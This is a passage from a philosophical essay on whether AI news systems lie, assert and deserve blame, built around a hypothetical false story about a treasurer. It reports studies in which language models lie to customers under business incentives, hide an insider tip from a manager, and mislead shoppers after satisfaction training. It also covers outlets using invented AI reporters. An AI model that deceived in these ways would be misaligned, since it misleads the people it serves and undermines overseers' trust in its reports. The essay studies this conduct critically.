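| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by about 0.29. The training seems to have made the assistant less committed to reporting what it knew, rather than confused about the products. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, such as advertising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its risks. It became more common, and the harm to shoppers' decisions associated with it nearly doubled.

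These results count against the view that models are indifferent to truth by nature. Before the training, the assistant's statements depended heavily on the facts, and rewarding satisfaction weakened that connection. The models were small and are now old, so we can't infer from the figures how indifferent current models are.

"Indifference" may also be too mild a word for what the training produced, because the false claims mostly matched what the customer hoped to hear. A model that always called the product perfect would look indifferent on this index, but so would a salesman who did the same to make a sale. Liang and colleagues use the term "effective intent" for the outcomes that a model prioritizes. Whether effective intent is enough for deception depends on how much intention deception requires.

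### Definitions with and without intention

The traditional definition of deception requires an intent to cause a false belief. Francis Ward and colleagues turned this into a formal test for AI systems. According to Tarsney (2024) in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, they define deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. They express this in structural causal games, which are diagrams of how agents' choices lead to outcomes that the agents value. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting, so it might have acted differently if the outcome had been guaranteed whatever it did.

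Suppose readers would believe that the town had suspended Reyes whatever the outlet published. An enemy who wanted to ruin her would not need to plant a story, but the outlet's model would presumably still write the item because it was instructed to. By this test, the enemy intends to mislead readers and the model doesn't.

Peter Park and colleagues define deception without requiring an intent to mislead. They call an AI system deceptive when it "systematically causes others to form false beliefs" as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. This covers a poker program that bluffs and a chatbot that flatters its users, regardless of either program's internal workings. Language Log's *AI deception?* points out that people wrote bluffing poker programs for decades without assuming the programs had minds, and that biologists describe monkeys as deceiving one another without assuming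 that monkeys think about each other's beliefs.

A functional definition still has to distinguish deception from accidental error. In the survey *AI Deception* (2025), Chen, Fang and colleagues look for three signs: the false statement becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what people believe and do. A fabricated reference that happens to impress one reader would not count as deception, and neither would a single confusion of two towns. However, their formal definition also requires the audience's belief to differ from the system's own, so it avoids the argument about whether a system has intentions but still assumes that it has beliefs.

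Tarsney avoids both by calling a statement deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they had seen all the relevant public information and had enough time to think about it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the town has suspended Reyes, and would put it near zero after reading both towns' minutes. If the item raises the reader's estimate to 80%, it is deceptive. The sentence "Ana Reyes has not commented on the missing funds" is true, because nobody has asked her, but it is also deceptive if it makes readers suspect her.

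Tarsney leaves out mental states mainly because philosophers will probably keep disagreeing about whether AI systems have any, and because a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whether or not it has them. He asks what readers would conclude for themselves, rather than what is true or rational, because he doesn't want developers or regulators to decide what people ought to believe.

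Tarsney's standard has trouble with scoops. If a confidential source correctly tells a reporter that a council is about to suspend its treasurer, while everything on the public record suggests that her job is safe, an accurate report would move readers away from what the record supports. The report might therefore count as deceptive, unless it is itself part of that record. The standard also counts every misleading honest mistake as deception. That is reasonable for protecting readers, but it doesn't settle who is to blame, and Tarsney accepts that a system's mental states may matter for blame.

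People's judgments of deception seem to follow fairly closely how far the listener is misled. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had models hold conversations such as one between a house seller and a buyer. They estimated the buyer's beliefs after each of the seller's messages and measured how far those beliefs were from the facts. This measure matched human ratings of deception better than the others they tried, including a count of false statements. The eight models they tested were deceptive in about 26% of turns, even with seemingly harmless goals. However, people who see a seller exaggerate may be assuming a motive to mislead.

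### Establishing what a model takes to be true

To test for lying rather than misleading effects, researchers need to find out what the model believes before giving it a reason to say something else. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, did this with more than 1,500 examples. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test has three steps:

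1. The researchers give the model a task, such as writing a press statement, in which the truth is inconvenient. Separately, they ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions.
2. Another model works out which answer each reply commits to. Vague replies count as evasions, and inconsistent neutral answers mean that the model has no belief about the matter.
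3. A program compares the statement with the belief. If they conflict, it records a lie. It compares the belief with the facts separately, to measure accuracy.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% of test cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. None was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or had no stable belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate about facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

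Some of the tasks are close to news work. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of task, including continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods and producing disinformation on request.

Ren and colleagues use the traditional definition of lying, but they test only whether a model's statement conflicts with its belief. They build the intention to mislead into the scenarios and don't check that the model has it. In many scenarios the user wants the false statement, and the people it might mislead are elsewhere. The model may be complying with a dishonest request without intending to make anyone believe the result.

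The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. This is some evidence that the labels are right, but answers given afterwards are weak evidence of what a model was doing when it wrote the statements.

Experiments on a model's inner workings give a better reason to think that such falsehoods differ from ordinary errors. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B to lie in answer to questions it could nearly always get right. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, it gave false answers only about as often as it ordinarily made mistakes. The model still had the right answer available, and a few components were largely responsible for replacing it with a false one. However, the experiment tested only lies that the researchers had explicitly asked for.

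### Giving a model a reason to lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test called KnownLieBench that separates a reason to lie from an order to lie. Its 112 cases come from eight areas of customer service, such as refunds, security deposits and debt collection. In 64 cases a written rule entitles the customer to something, and in the other 48 a refusal is correct. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about what the rule and the customer's record imply. They score the model for lying only on cases where the customer is owed something and the model answered the neutral question correctly.

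The model then deals with a simulated customer for up to ten turns. In one condition, it has a private business objective that favours the company but never mentions lying. For example, a model under pressure to keep refunds in store credit might invent a policy about opened packages to deny a refund to the customer's card. In another condition, the researchers tell it to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. A control condition has no conflicting incentive. The table gives the share of scored conversations with a lie for seven of the 18 models, averaged over customers with low, medium and high trust in the agent.

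| Model | No incentive | Business incentive | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5% | 37.5% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.1% | 53.1% | 86.4% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro made false claims 2% of the time without the incentive and 53% of the time with it. Ignorance can't explain that increase, because the model had just shown that it knew the entitlement. Nor does soft bullshit explain it well, because an indifferent speaker's falsehoods shouldn't depend so much on who profits from them. Generalizing about language models would also be misleading, since the table shows that some deceived when it was merely useful, some mainly when told to, and two almost never. Gemini 3.5 Flash lied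 three times as often under the incentive as the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models aren't always more honest.

The rates probably overstate lying a little. The neutral question establishes only that the model knows what the customer is owed, but the researchers also counted other falsehoods, such as invented fees, as lies. Among the 15 models with full records, about a third of the lies under the incentive occurred in conversations where the agent mentioned the customer's entitlement at some point. Without those conversations, the average rate falls from 21.9% to 14.7%.

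Models lied about as often to trusting customers as to distrustful ones, but their lies succeeded far more often with trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, about 18% of lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. The customers were simulated, but trust could well have the same effect on readers of a local news site who have no particular reason to check its stories.

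An editor could adapt this test by giving the model the documents about the two treasurers and asking in neutral terms which town's treasurer had lost her job. She would then tell it that the site badly needs a local scandal and ask again. If its answer changes from the right town to the wrong one, she should stop using it.

### Four steps from a false answer to a goal

An incentive can change what a model says without the model intending to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov asks what more we would need to know to establish that intent, and distinguishes between a false answer, a preference for the false answer, sensitivity to the gain from misleading someone, and a goal of the model's own.

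A false answer doesn't show that the model gave it the highest probability, because software that picks words with some randomness sometimes picks a less probable one. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen a log with seven warnings and asked questions such as whether it recorded more than five. He measured the probability each model assigned to the true and false answers before the software picked one. The software sometimes picked the false answer even when the model had assigned the true one a higher probability. When the software's settings allowed a false answer, it picked one about a fifth of the time. When he used a random selector instead, about 53% of the answers were false, even though deception played no part in the choice.

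A news draft could go wrong in the same way. The model might give the actual treasurer's name the highest probability, but if the software picks "Reyes" instead, the rest of the item will probably be about her.

Even if a model prefers the false answer, that preference might not depend on whether anyone is misled. To test this, Shkolnikov adapted a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, used an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager. In his version, a trading system called Alpha gets a confidential tip about a merger and makes a successful trade. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had inside information. In some cases Amy knows only what Alpha reports, and in others she has already seen the tip, so a denial can't fool her.

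Both models favoured concealment more when Amy didn't know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This is the best evidence in his study for something like an intention to mislead, because it suggests that the denial depended partly on whether it could work. Ward and colleagues test for a similar dependence. But the effect varied greatly with wording, from 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "yes" meant admitting the tip to 8 and 1 when "no" meant admitting it. A follow-up on the wording of Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

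Shkolnikov couldn't establish whether the models were responding to the money. He varied the rules so that hiding the tip would either protect Alpha's profit or forfeit it, but the models didn't reliably keep track of which rule applied. Telling Alpha to maximize returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profit, but also by 3 points when it forfeited the profit. Qwen's preference rose by 9 and 4 points. A trader who cared about the profit would have become more honest when concealment forfeited it. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are only a hint that the instruction made the models act like a stereotypical greedy trader rather than pursue the stated goal.

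To find out where the strategy came from, Shkolnikov gave the models a goal and a motive for hiding the tip, with or without an explicit plan to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the plan raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, and the difference remained large when the models could reason before answering. So a goal and a motive didn't have the same effect as a plan, at least for these two fairly small models. Any deception that the prompt doesn't spell out could still come from training on human writing, which is full of deception. Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment he knows of shows a model with a deceptive goal of its own.

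Lying doesn't require a goal of one's own. An employee who tells customers a falsehood because her boss wants the sale is lying, even if she doesn't care about the sale. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside. The source of the goal matters more for deciding how much blame belongs to whoever supplied it than for deciding whether someone lied.

### Is the model only playing a part?

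In all these experiments, the model played an assigned role, such as a shop assistant or a trader under pressure. One can object that the character is lying, while the model just writes what such a character would say. Shkolnikov compares the model to someone reading out a misleading script, where the deceptive strategy comes from the script rather than the reader.

He tried to separate the character's aims from the model's. He told the models that Alpha was fictional and that they had their own score in the experiment, which sometimes rewarded the opposite of what was good for Alpha. Alpha's interests and the model's own score both affected the answers, but the score had the larger effect (6 points against 1 for Gemma, and 11 against 3 for Qwen). A model that was purely in character should have ignored its own score. But this comparison was also exploratory, the two rewards weren't equally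 large, and the prompt had supplied the score.

The person on the other end is misled no matter who the liar is. Shkolnikov accepts this, and remarks that even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers. For a similar reason, Von Klinski and colleagues judged personas by the assistant's default beliefs. A con artist who dresses up as a bank inspector is playing a part, but he is still deceiving people. News readers are like his victims because, unlike a theatre audience, they haven't agreed to watch a performance.

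The objection is more useful as a warning about what to infer from these experiments. If a model lies only in certain roles, its lies reveal more about the instructions than about what it would do without them. In KnownLieBench, the models almost never made false claims when the instructions gave them no reason to. That is reassuring about their default behaviour, but an outlet's owner writes the instructions and could make a mostly honest model dishonest by adding a sentence about needing more clicks.

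### Four versions of the Reyes item

The published words could be identical in each of these versions. In all of them, the town has not suspended Reyes.

| What happened | Description | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The software presents two towns' documents as one story, and the model takes the suspended treasurer to be Reyes. | Error | Asked neutrally about the same documents, the model also names Reyes. With the towns clearly separated, it gets the story right. |
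| The documents don't settle who lost her job. The item needs a name, so the model supplies one. | Bullshit | The model names Reyes about as often whichever town the documents favour, and has no stable answer to neutral questions. |
| The model takes the suspended treasurer to be the neighbouring town's. Its instructions call for a local scandal, so it names Reyes in order to make readers believe it. | Lie | Its neutral answers are right, it names Reyes only under the incentive, and it does so much less when readers already know the truth. |
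| The owner tunes the model on clicks. Over hundreds of items, it increasingly attaches local names to other towns' scandals. | Functional deception | Such errors become more common as they attract more clicks, they recur in similar stories, and readers believe them. |

The descriptions can overlap. A lie that a model tells repeatedly because lying brings it some benefit is also functional deception. In the last row, the model might have learned from the clicks either to lie or to disregard which town a story came from. On Tarsney's standard, all four items are deceptive because each leaves readers worse informed about Reyes than the public record would.

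Lying is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence of both a belief and an aim. KnownLieBench comes fairly close to showing the belief, and Shkolnikov's experiment with Amy gives limited evidence of the aim, but no experiment described here establishes both in the same model. People who think that having an intention just means behaving as if you have it could reasonably say that some models already lie, while those who think intentions require more will probably call the same behaviour functional deception.

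The original item's claim about the suspension looks like an error, but its citation looks like bullshit. The software had confused the towns, and nothing in the outlet's instructions encouraged it to report a scandal. That confusion doesn't explain why the model cited an article that never mentions Reyes.

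## Does a generated news item assert anything, and for whom?

Hardly any readers of the Reyes item could have checked the council's records. If they believed the item, it was because they assumed somebody was vouching for it. Most news works like this. To assert something is to present it as true and become answerable for it. When a reporter asserts that the town has suspended its treasurer, readers can ask how she knows, complain if she is wrong and trust her less next time. A thermometer that reads ten degrees too high is broken, but it isn't answerable for the error.

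If the outlet's system can't assert anything, either someone else asserted that the town had suspended Reyes or nobody did. If nobody did, readers were relying on a guarantee that no one had given.

### Two conditions on an asserter

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold in *AI assertion* that something can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

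If training determines what a model's outputs are for, the outputs of a model that has only been pretrained serve just to continue text. Butlin and Viebahn think such a model fails the first condition. Developers usually train models further for "correctness" or for "groundedness", which roughly means agreement with the documents supplied, and models trained in these ways may meet the condition.

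The outlet's model probably meets this condition too. It might not if the owner had tuned it to get clicks until it put local names into stories about other towns' scandals, because the function of those sentences would then be to attract readers. But writing to attract readers doesn't by itself rule out description, since human reporters also write to sell papers.

The second condition comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms, such as saying only what you have good reason to think true. These norms govern speech partly because others react when someone breaks them, by objecting, demanding a retraction or no longer listening. A system that nobody could treat this way wouldn't be taking part in the practice, however accurate its sentences were. Butlin and Viebahn argue that even models trained for correctness don't meet this condition, and so can't assert.

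Someone can assert things without facing a real risk of punishment. An anonymous tipster nobody can trace still asserts things, because he is the kind of being others could reproach if they found him.

### Is retraining a sanction?

People can reproach a chatbot, and it will usually apologize, but it loses nothing by apologizing, and the apology may have no effect on its next conversation. Retraining a model or withdrawing it from use seems a more serious response than reproach.

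Retraining resembles a sanction in that developers do it partly in response to false statements and it changes what the model writes, but recalibrating a thermometer is similar in both respects. A public correction works on a reporter because she would rather avoid it and understands that it responds to what she wrote. Retraining would work just as well on a model that had no preference about it and didn't understand why it was happening.

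Retraining might also penalize the wrong thing. The instance that drafted the Reyes item stopped running long before anyone complained, so retraining would change only later instances. This objection isn't decisive, because a fine for a company's misconduct may hurt shareholders who bought in afterwards, and most people still regard it as a sanction on the company. But a company, unlike a model, has money to lose and directors who want to keep it.

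The bigger problem is that Butlin and Viebahn's condition concerns sanctions by the agents a system interacts with, and neither Reyes nor her neighbours can retrain the outlet's model or withdraw it. Chatbot users have slightly more influence because developers may train later versions on their ratings, but a user who clicks thumbs-down is mostly giving the developer data rather than sanctioning the chatbot.

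An AI agent might qualify as making assertions if it wrote under one name for years, remembered its corrections, and checked accusations more carefully because past mistakes had lost it readers. Its readers could sanction it by ignoring it, and it would be hard to deny that this was a sanction unless sanctions have to hurt. The systems that most newsrooms use are nothing like this, so Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion seems right for them.

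### Prayers for rain

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Speech acts are things people do by speaking, such as asserting and promising. On an analysis Tiehen adapts from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, someone asserts that it is raining by uttering a sentence that means this and intending a listener to believe it because the listener recognizes that intention. Forming such an intention requires what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to attribute states such as beliefs and intentions to oneself and others.

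Tiehen argues that language models lack this ability because they don't understand causes. He draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrates Pearl's point with church records from Murcia, in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on days within a month of the church's prayers for rain than on other days. The prayers may have caused the rain, or droughts may have caused the prayers and also tended to end in rain, as the economists who studied the records think. The correlation fits both explanations, and Pearl holds that nothing can learn causes from correlations unless it starts with some causal assumptions, which standard language models don't have.

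The rest of the argument treats theory of mind as a causal theory, made up of claims such as "belief and desire combine to cause action". A system that doesn't understand causation can't understand those claims, so it has no concept of belief. It therefore can't intend to produce a belief in anyone, and can't assert. Tiehen can still accept that models may have other kinds of intentions and that their words have ordinary meanings. The Reyes item could still mean in English that the town had suspended her, even though nobody meant it.

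The weakest premise is Pearl's, which Tiehen admits is contested. The records of prayer and rain contain only correlations, but a language model's training text is full of statements about causes, including explanations of why praying for rain doesn't work. Learning about causation from such text is different from inferring causes from correlations. Developers also train models on the results of the models' own actions, such as changing a program and running it again, which is more like an experiment than passive observation.

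Tiehen also sets aside a rival account, on which people understand others by simulating them rather than by applying a causal theory. Models do fairly well on standard tests of theory of mind, though he attributes this to a mechanism unlike the human one. Shkolnikov's experiment with the trading manager Amy is a further difficulty for Tiehen, because both models favoured concealment more when she didn't already know the truth. But the effect depended heavily on wording, so it doesn't refute him.

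### Giving one's word

Almotahari thinks someone who asserts something gives their word. In the best cases, listeners gain knowledge from this because the speaker takes account of what they want to find out and tries to get it right for them. He calls this attitude discursive respect and argues that a cooperative speaker must have it.

Almotahari also argues that respect within a joint project calls for respect in return. If you take my goals into account and I ignore yours, I am "mooching" off you. So if language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them the same. He thinks we don't owe current models this, and concludes that they have no such respect for us, can't be cooperative speakers and can't assert.

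Someone could reply that models make "quasi-assertions", which do the same job as assertions without the attitudes. Almotahari answers that quasi-assertions either depend on cooperation, in which case models can't make them, or pass on knowledge in a different way than humans do.

It is odd to infer what a model is like from what we owe it. Someone impressed by how carefully chatbots attend to a user's question could reverse the argument and conclude that we do owe them something. The argument also suits conversation better than news, since a county reporter writes for thousands of strangers who owe her little beyond a fair reading. But it does describe something readers hope for in a reporter and may wrongly assume when they see a byline.

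### Who else could be vouching?

In a passage that Almotahari quotes, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller (2020) ask why an airport announcement should stop being an assertion when a computer makes it instead of an employee. The message has the same function, and passengers learn from it in the same way. Freiman and Miller call what machines provide in such cases "quasi-testimony," which lets them say that people can learn from a machine's words without treating the machine as a person.

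Passengers can also complain to the airport if the announcement sends them to the wrong gate. This suggests that the airport is making the assertion through the computer. Butlin and Viebahn discuss such proxy assertions, which a person makes through words that an AI system generates. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that law or convention could assign responsibility for artificial speech to someone other than the machine that produced it.

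An outlet's owner can assert something that the owner has never read. Nobody at a bank reads most of its customers' monthly statements, but the bank is still telling them how much money they have, because it committed itself in advance when it set up the system and sent out the results under its name. An outlet that automatically publishes its software's work does much the same, even if it doesn't expressly take responsibility for its systems as some publishers do. So the outlet asserted that the town had suspended Reyes, although nobody there had considered whether that was true.

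With AI assistants, it is harder to say who is making the assertion. The developer doesn't choose the question and often warns that answers may be wrong, while the publishers whose articles the assistant cites didn't write the answer. A court in Munich has had to rule on whose statement an AI summary is. A general warning can make an assertion more tentative, but a company that invites people to get their news from its assistant can't plausibly claim to be asserting nothing.

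Knowing who vouches for a claim doesn't establish that they had good grounds for it. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, asks what would entitle a reliable chatbot to give a citizen a yes-or-no answer about whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. He draws on the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought a mathematical assertion requires a proof. Jülich's counterpart to a proof is a certificate of entitlement, which an auditor can check and the public can contest. A link to council minutes recording Reyes's suspension would have partly served as a certificate, but the link under the actual item only looked like one.

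Another possibility is that nobody is asserting anything and readers are joining in a pretence. Fintan Mallory argued in 2023 that using a chatbot is a kind of make-believe, in which we treat its output as if it meant something and can learn real facts by doing so. Similarly, someone who says that Lecce is in the heel of the Italian boot tells you where Lecce is by pretending that Italy is a boot. This account reasonably describes how people chat with a character they know to be artificial. It doesn't fit the neighbours who read the Reyes item as ordinary news, because they didn't know there was anything to pretend.

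### Reporters who don't exist

The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) reports that "Geneviève Tremblay", the Quebec correspondent of We News, was an AI persona, as were all her colleagues, including the editor-in-chief, "Gordon Halloway". We News says it is based in Hong Kong and covers more than 100 Canadian cities. Originality.ai, a detection company, classified just over 200 of Tremblay's articles as AI-generated, and its chief executive said they were rewritten from stories by outlets such as CBC and the Montreal Gazette.

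We News labelled the personas' profiles as AI-generated, although their photos looked like real people. The site's operator was much harder to identify. When The Canadian Press tried to question the personas through the site's chat, it received only error messages, and its email to the listed contact address bounced. By early October the site was still online but seemed to have disappeared from Google's search results, and it isn't clear why.

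The other case is "Dr." Aria Bloom. *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes the journalist Alberto Puliafito, who calls her a fictional reporter. By November 2026 her title had changed from "Dr." to "AI Research Agent", but she still had what Puliafito calls her "synthetic lab coat". He complains that nobody behind her "has a name on the door".

Both cases show that a publisher can disclose that a reporter is artificial and still leave readers with nobody to hold responsible for the story. If the story is a proxy assertion, readers cannot tell who is making it.

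Inventing an author without disclosing it is worse, because readers normally take a byline to mean that a particular person did the work and will answer for it. Making up that person so that readers will believe she exists is deception on the traditional definition, even if every sentence below her name is true. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, reports that Brown Brothers, the new owner of Space Daily, created the engineer to sign the site's articles. A reader who accepted a claim about rockets on her authority might have formed a true belief, but for a reason that the company had made up.

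In the News Literacy Project's *Bloomberg, CNN quote NLP experts on AI-generated news*, the group's Peter Adams says that another outlet's invented authors duped people into thinking they were reading "an actual journalist who has a concern for being fair". That concern is close to the attitude Almotahari thinks a speaker must have.

Pen names are different, because a real person did the work. Sports Illustrated offered roughly this explanation after Futurism, a technology news site, asked about authors on the magazine's website whose portraits were AI-generated. Those authors then disappeared from the site. According to PBS, the magazine said that a contractor, AdVon Commerce, had assured it that humans wrote the articles, and that the contractor had its writers use a pen name. Even if that was true, the pages did more than protect a writer's privacy. An article from Santa Clara University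 argues that the real problem was presenting the content as reviews by legitimate-looking people.

Whether We News deceived its readers is less clear. Anyone who opened Tremblay's profile could learn what she was, but someone who saw only her name above an article might not. If the operators expected most readers to miss the label, and wanted them to, they were still trying to deceive. A human name alone doesn't prove that intent. Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026) features Walter, an AI agent that has published thousands of articles for an Alaskan outlet. Nathaniel Herz, an editor at another Alaskan publication, interviewed Walter knowing it was software, so the name didn't mislead him.

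Invented reporters can also deceive sources and editors. Tom's Hardware describes The Wire by Acutus, a site whose bots asked real people for quotes under fake bylines. "Daniel Robson" fooled editors at several Canadian outlets, which removed his articles after learning that he did not appear to be real. He had refused a video call with an editor in Turkey, who then asked a Canadian editor, Les Perreaux, to vouch for him. Perreaux told The Canadian Press that the human pretending to be someone else was a bigger part of the story than AI.

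According to Press Gazette, Futurism found that Brown Brothers had laid off dozens of writers at sites it bought and effectively replaced them with AI. A collective byline such as "Editorial Team" would avoid naming a made-up person, but it would still mislead readers if no team had seen the article.

If the outlet had put an invented reporter's name on the Reyes item, it would have deliberately deceived readers about the reporter as well as making an accidental error about Reyes, and correcting that error would have left the false byline in place.

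## Could the system itself deserve blame?

People can be careless or cruel without asserting anything. So even if the outlet's model didn't assert that the town had suspended Ana Reyes, it might still deserve blame for the item. Moral blame requires more than causing harm, because it implies that someone behaved badly and could have done better.

### Knowledge, control and reasons

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions that anything must meet before we can fairly hold it responsible. It must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and to act on those judgments. It must have the information it needs to make those judgments, or reasonable access to that information. And it must have control over which option it takes. A dog acts on its desires but can't judge them, so it fails the first condition.

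List's condition about information excuses people who are cut off from the facts through no fault of their own. The instance that drafted the Reyes item was in roughly that position, because it had only what the grouping program gave it, presented as one story. That is a fairly good excuse for getting the suspension wrong, but not for the citation, because the instance had the cited article, which never mentioned Reyes.

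The drafting model had some control. It couldn't phone the town clerk, but it could have left out the name or written that the documents were unclear. An agent that can search public records and hold a story has much more control, so the same mistake would be harder to excuse.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that models have the kind of control that blame requires. He argues that picking a model's words with some randomness makes the result unpredictable without making it the model's own choice. We don't blame someone for harm they cause during an epileptic seizure, because the movement doesn't express anything they are committed to, and he thinks a model's output doesn't either. He argues that even a reasoning model that generates several explanations and selects the most common one doesn't endorse it as its own conclusion.

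Keshet is surely right about randomness. But describing how software picks words doesn't settle whether reasons influence what it writes, just as describing a reporter's neurons wouldn't settle whether reasons influence her writing. His account of training also covers only pretraining. Later training that rewards good answers could make a model more sensitive to reasons.

That leaves the ability to recognize and respond to moral reasons. A current model can explain why a newspaper should take special care before accusing a named person of wrongdoing, but it must also act on that reason when it drafts a story. In the KnownLieBench tests of customer service, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never lied, even when ordered to. An agent that saw a reason not to lie would behave this way, but so would a system that had merely learned to avoid a certain kind of sentence. To tell them apart, researchers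 could ask for the same false refusal as part of a training exercise that the customer had agreed to. A system that recognized what is wrong with lying should see that the reason not to lie no longer applies.

### Faults, reasons and penalties

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that moral responsibility includes attributability as well as answerability and accountability. Something is attributable to you if it reflects on what sort of agent you are. One of his examples is a mother who can't stop caring about her son, a serial killer, even though she judges him to be worthless. Shoemaker thinks her love reveals something about her, but that asking her to justify it would be pointless because it doesn't rest on reasons. Smith (2012) discusses this example in a reply, also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*.

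A news system could similarly have faults of its own that it can't answer for. In KnownLieBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro lied far more often than Claude Opus 4.8 when given the same cases and the same business incentive, so the difference seems to come from the models themselves. An editor could reasonably call DeepSeek V4 Pro less honest. This may still be much less than Shoemaker has in mind, since he is concerned with an agent's deepest commitments, and we can call one brand of ladder less safe than another without thinking that ladders have commitments.

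Answerability is harder to establish, even though a chatbot will give reasons whenever someone asks. If Reyes asked why the item named her, the model might reply that it had relied on council minutes and a county newspaper. But models also give fluent reasons for choices that software made for them at random, so this reply wouldn't show that those sources had guided the draft.

Smith distinguishes asking someone to justify a thing from asking them to explain it. "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, because people aren't short for a reason. On her view, we are answerable for whatever reflects our judgments about reasons, even if we never considered those reasons consciously or have forgotten them. So the system isn't excused just because the drafting instance no longer exists to explain itself. A reporter who has forgotten why she wrote a sentence is still answerable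 for it, provided she had a reason at the time. But if the model added the link only because links tend to follow sentences like that one, it had no such reason.

Accountability looks even further off, because penalizing a current system takes away nothing it cares about. But Smith rejects Shoemaker's division. She argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that what he calls accountability is just answerability for breaking an obligation to somebody. If she's right, a system that acted on its own reasons and wronged Reyes would be open to moral criticism, even if no penalty could affect it. Whether those reasons really guided the system would then matter more than whether anyone could punish it.

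### If we can blame companies

We already hold some things responsible that aren't people. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy at every level, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. List, who takes the case from Philip Pettit, calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks holding the company itself responsible might have closed it.

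Pettit argues that this wouldn't be just a figure of speech. Economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals and beliefs, which is a good, though provisional, reason to think they are agents. A well-organized company can also have an ethics committee and a compliance department, so we can challenge what it does and get a reasoned reply. He calls such an agent "conversable".

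List sees no reason in principle why software couldn't meet the same conditions. He suggests that companies are already a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of chips. But he avoids arguing that a machine must be responsible because nobody else is. A hurricane can do damage without anyone being to blame, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible.

List thought in 2021 that existing systems might not meet the conditions. Today's chatbots are far easier to reason with than the drones and self-driving cars he discussed, but a conversable system must also act on the reasons it is given. If Reyes persuaded the outlet's chatbot that the item was unfair, but the item stayed online and the next one repeated it, persuading the chatbot would have achieved very little.

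List acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. A company may be able to respond to reasons only because its members can, and an AI system has no members. He replies that what matters is whether the whole entity responds to reasons, not how it does so. But Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, hold that the differences make companies the wrong model for AI. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, don't think a machine would qualify as a moral agent even if it had knowledge and control.

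The analogy does show that a responsible agent needn't be a single human being. But companies are an easy case, because a complaint to a company can reach people who understand what it did. List's policy proposal allows for this by permitting autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives have taken on full responsibility for them. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. A local news site would also find it much simpler to have somebody accept responsibility in advance than to build a moral agent.

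### Does blame need someone who can feel it?

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, calls it "almost a foregone conclusion" that robots can't be morally responsible. They seem to lack consciousness and empathy, and holding them accountable looks senseless. If the outlet's system can't feel guilty and has nothing to lose, it's unclear what blaming it would achieve.

How serious this is depends on what blame is. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, describe three kinds of theory. In the first, blaming someone means judging that they have earned a poor moral grade or shown ill will, which the blamer can do calmly. In the second, blame involves resentment or indignation. In the third, blame is defined by its purpose, which may be to make the wrongdoer feel sorry.

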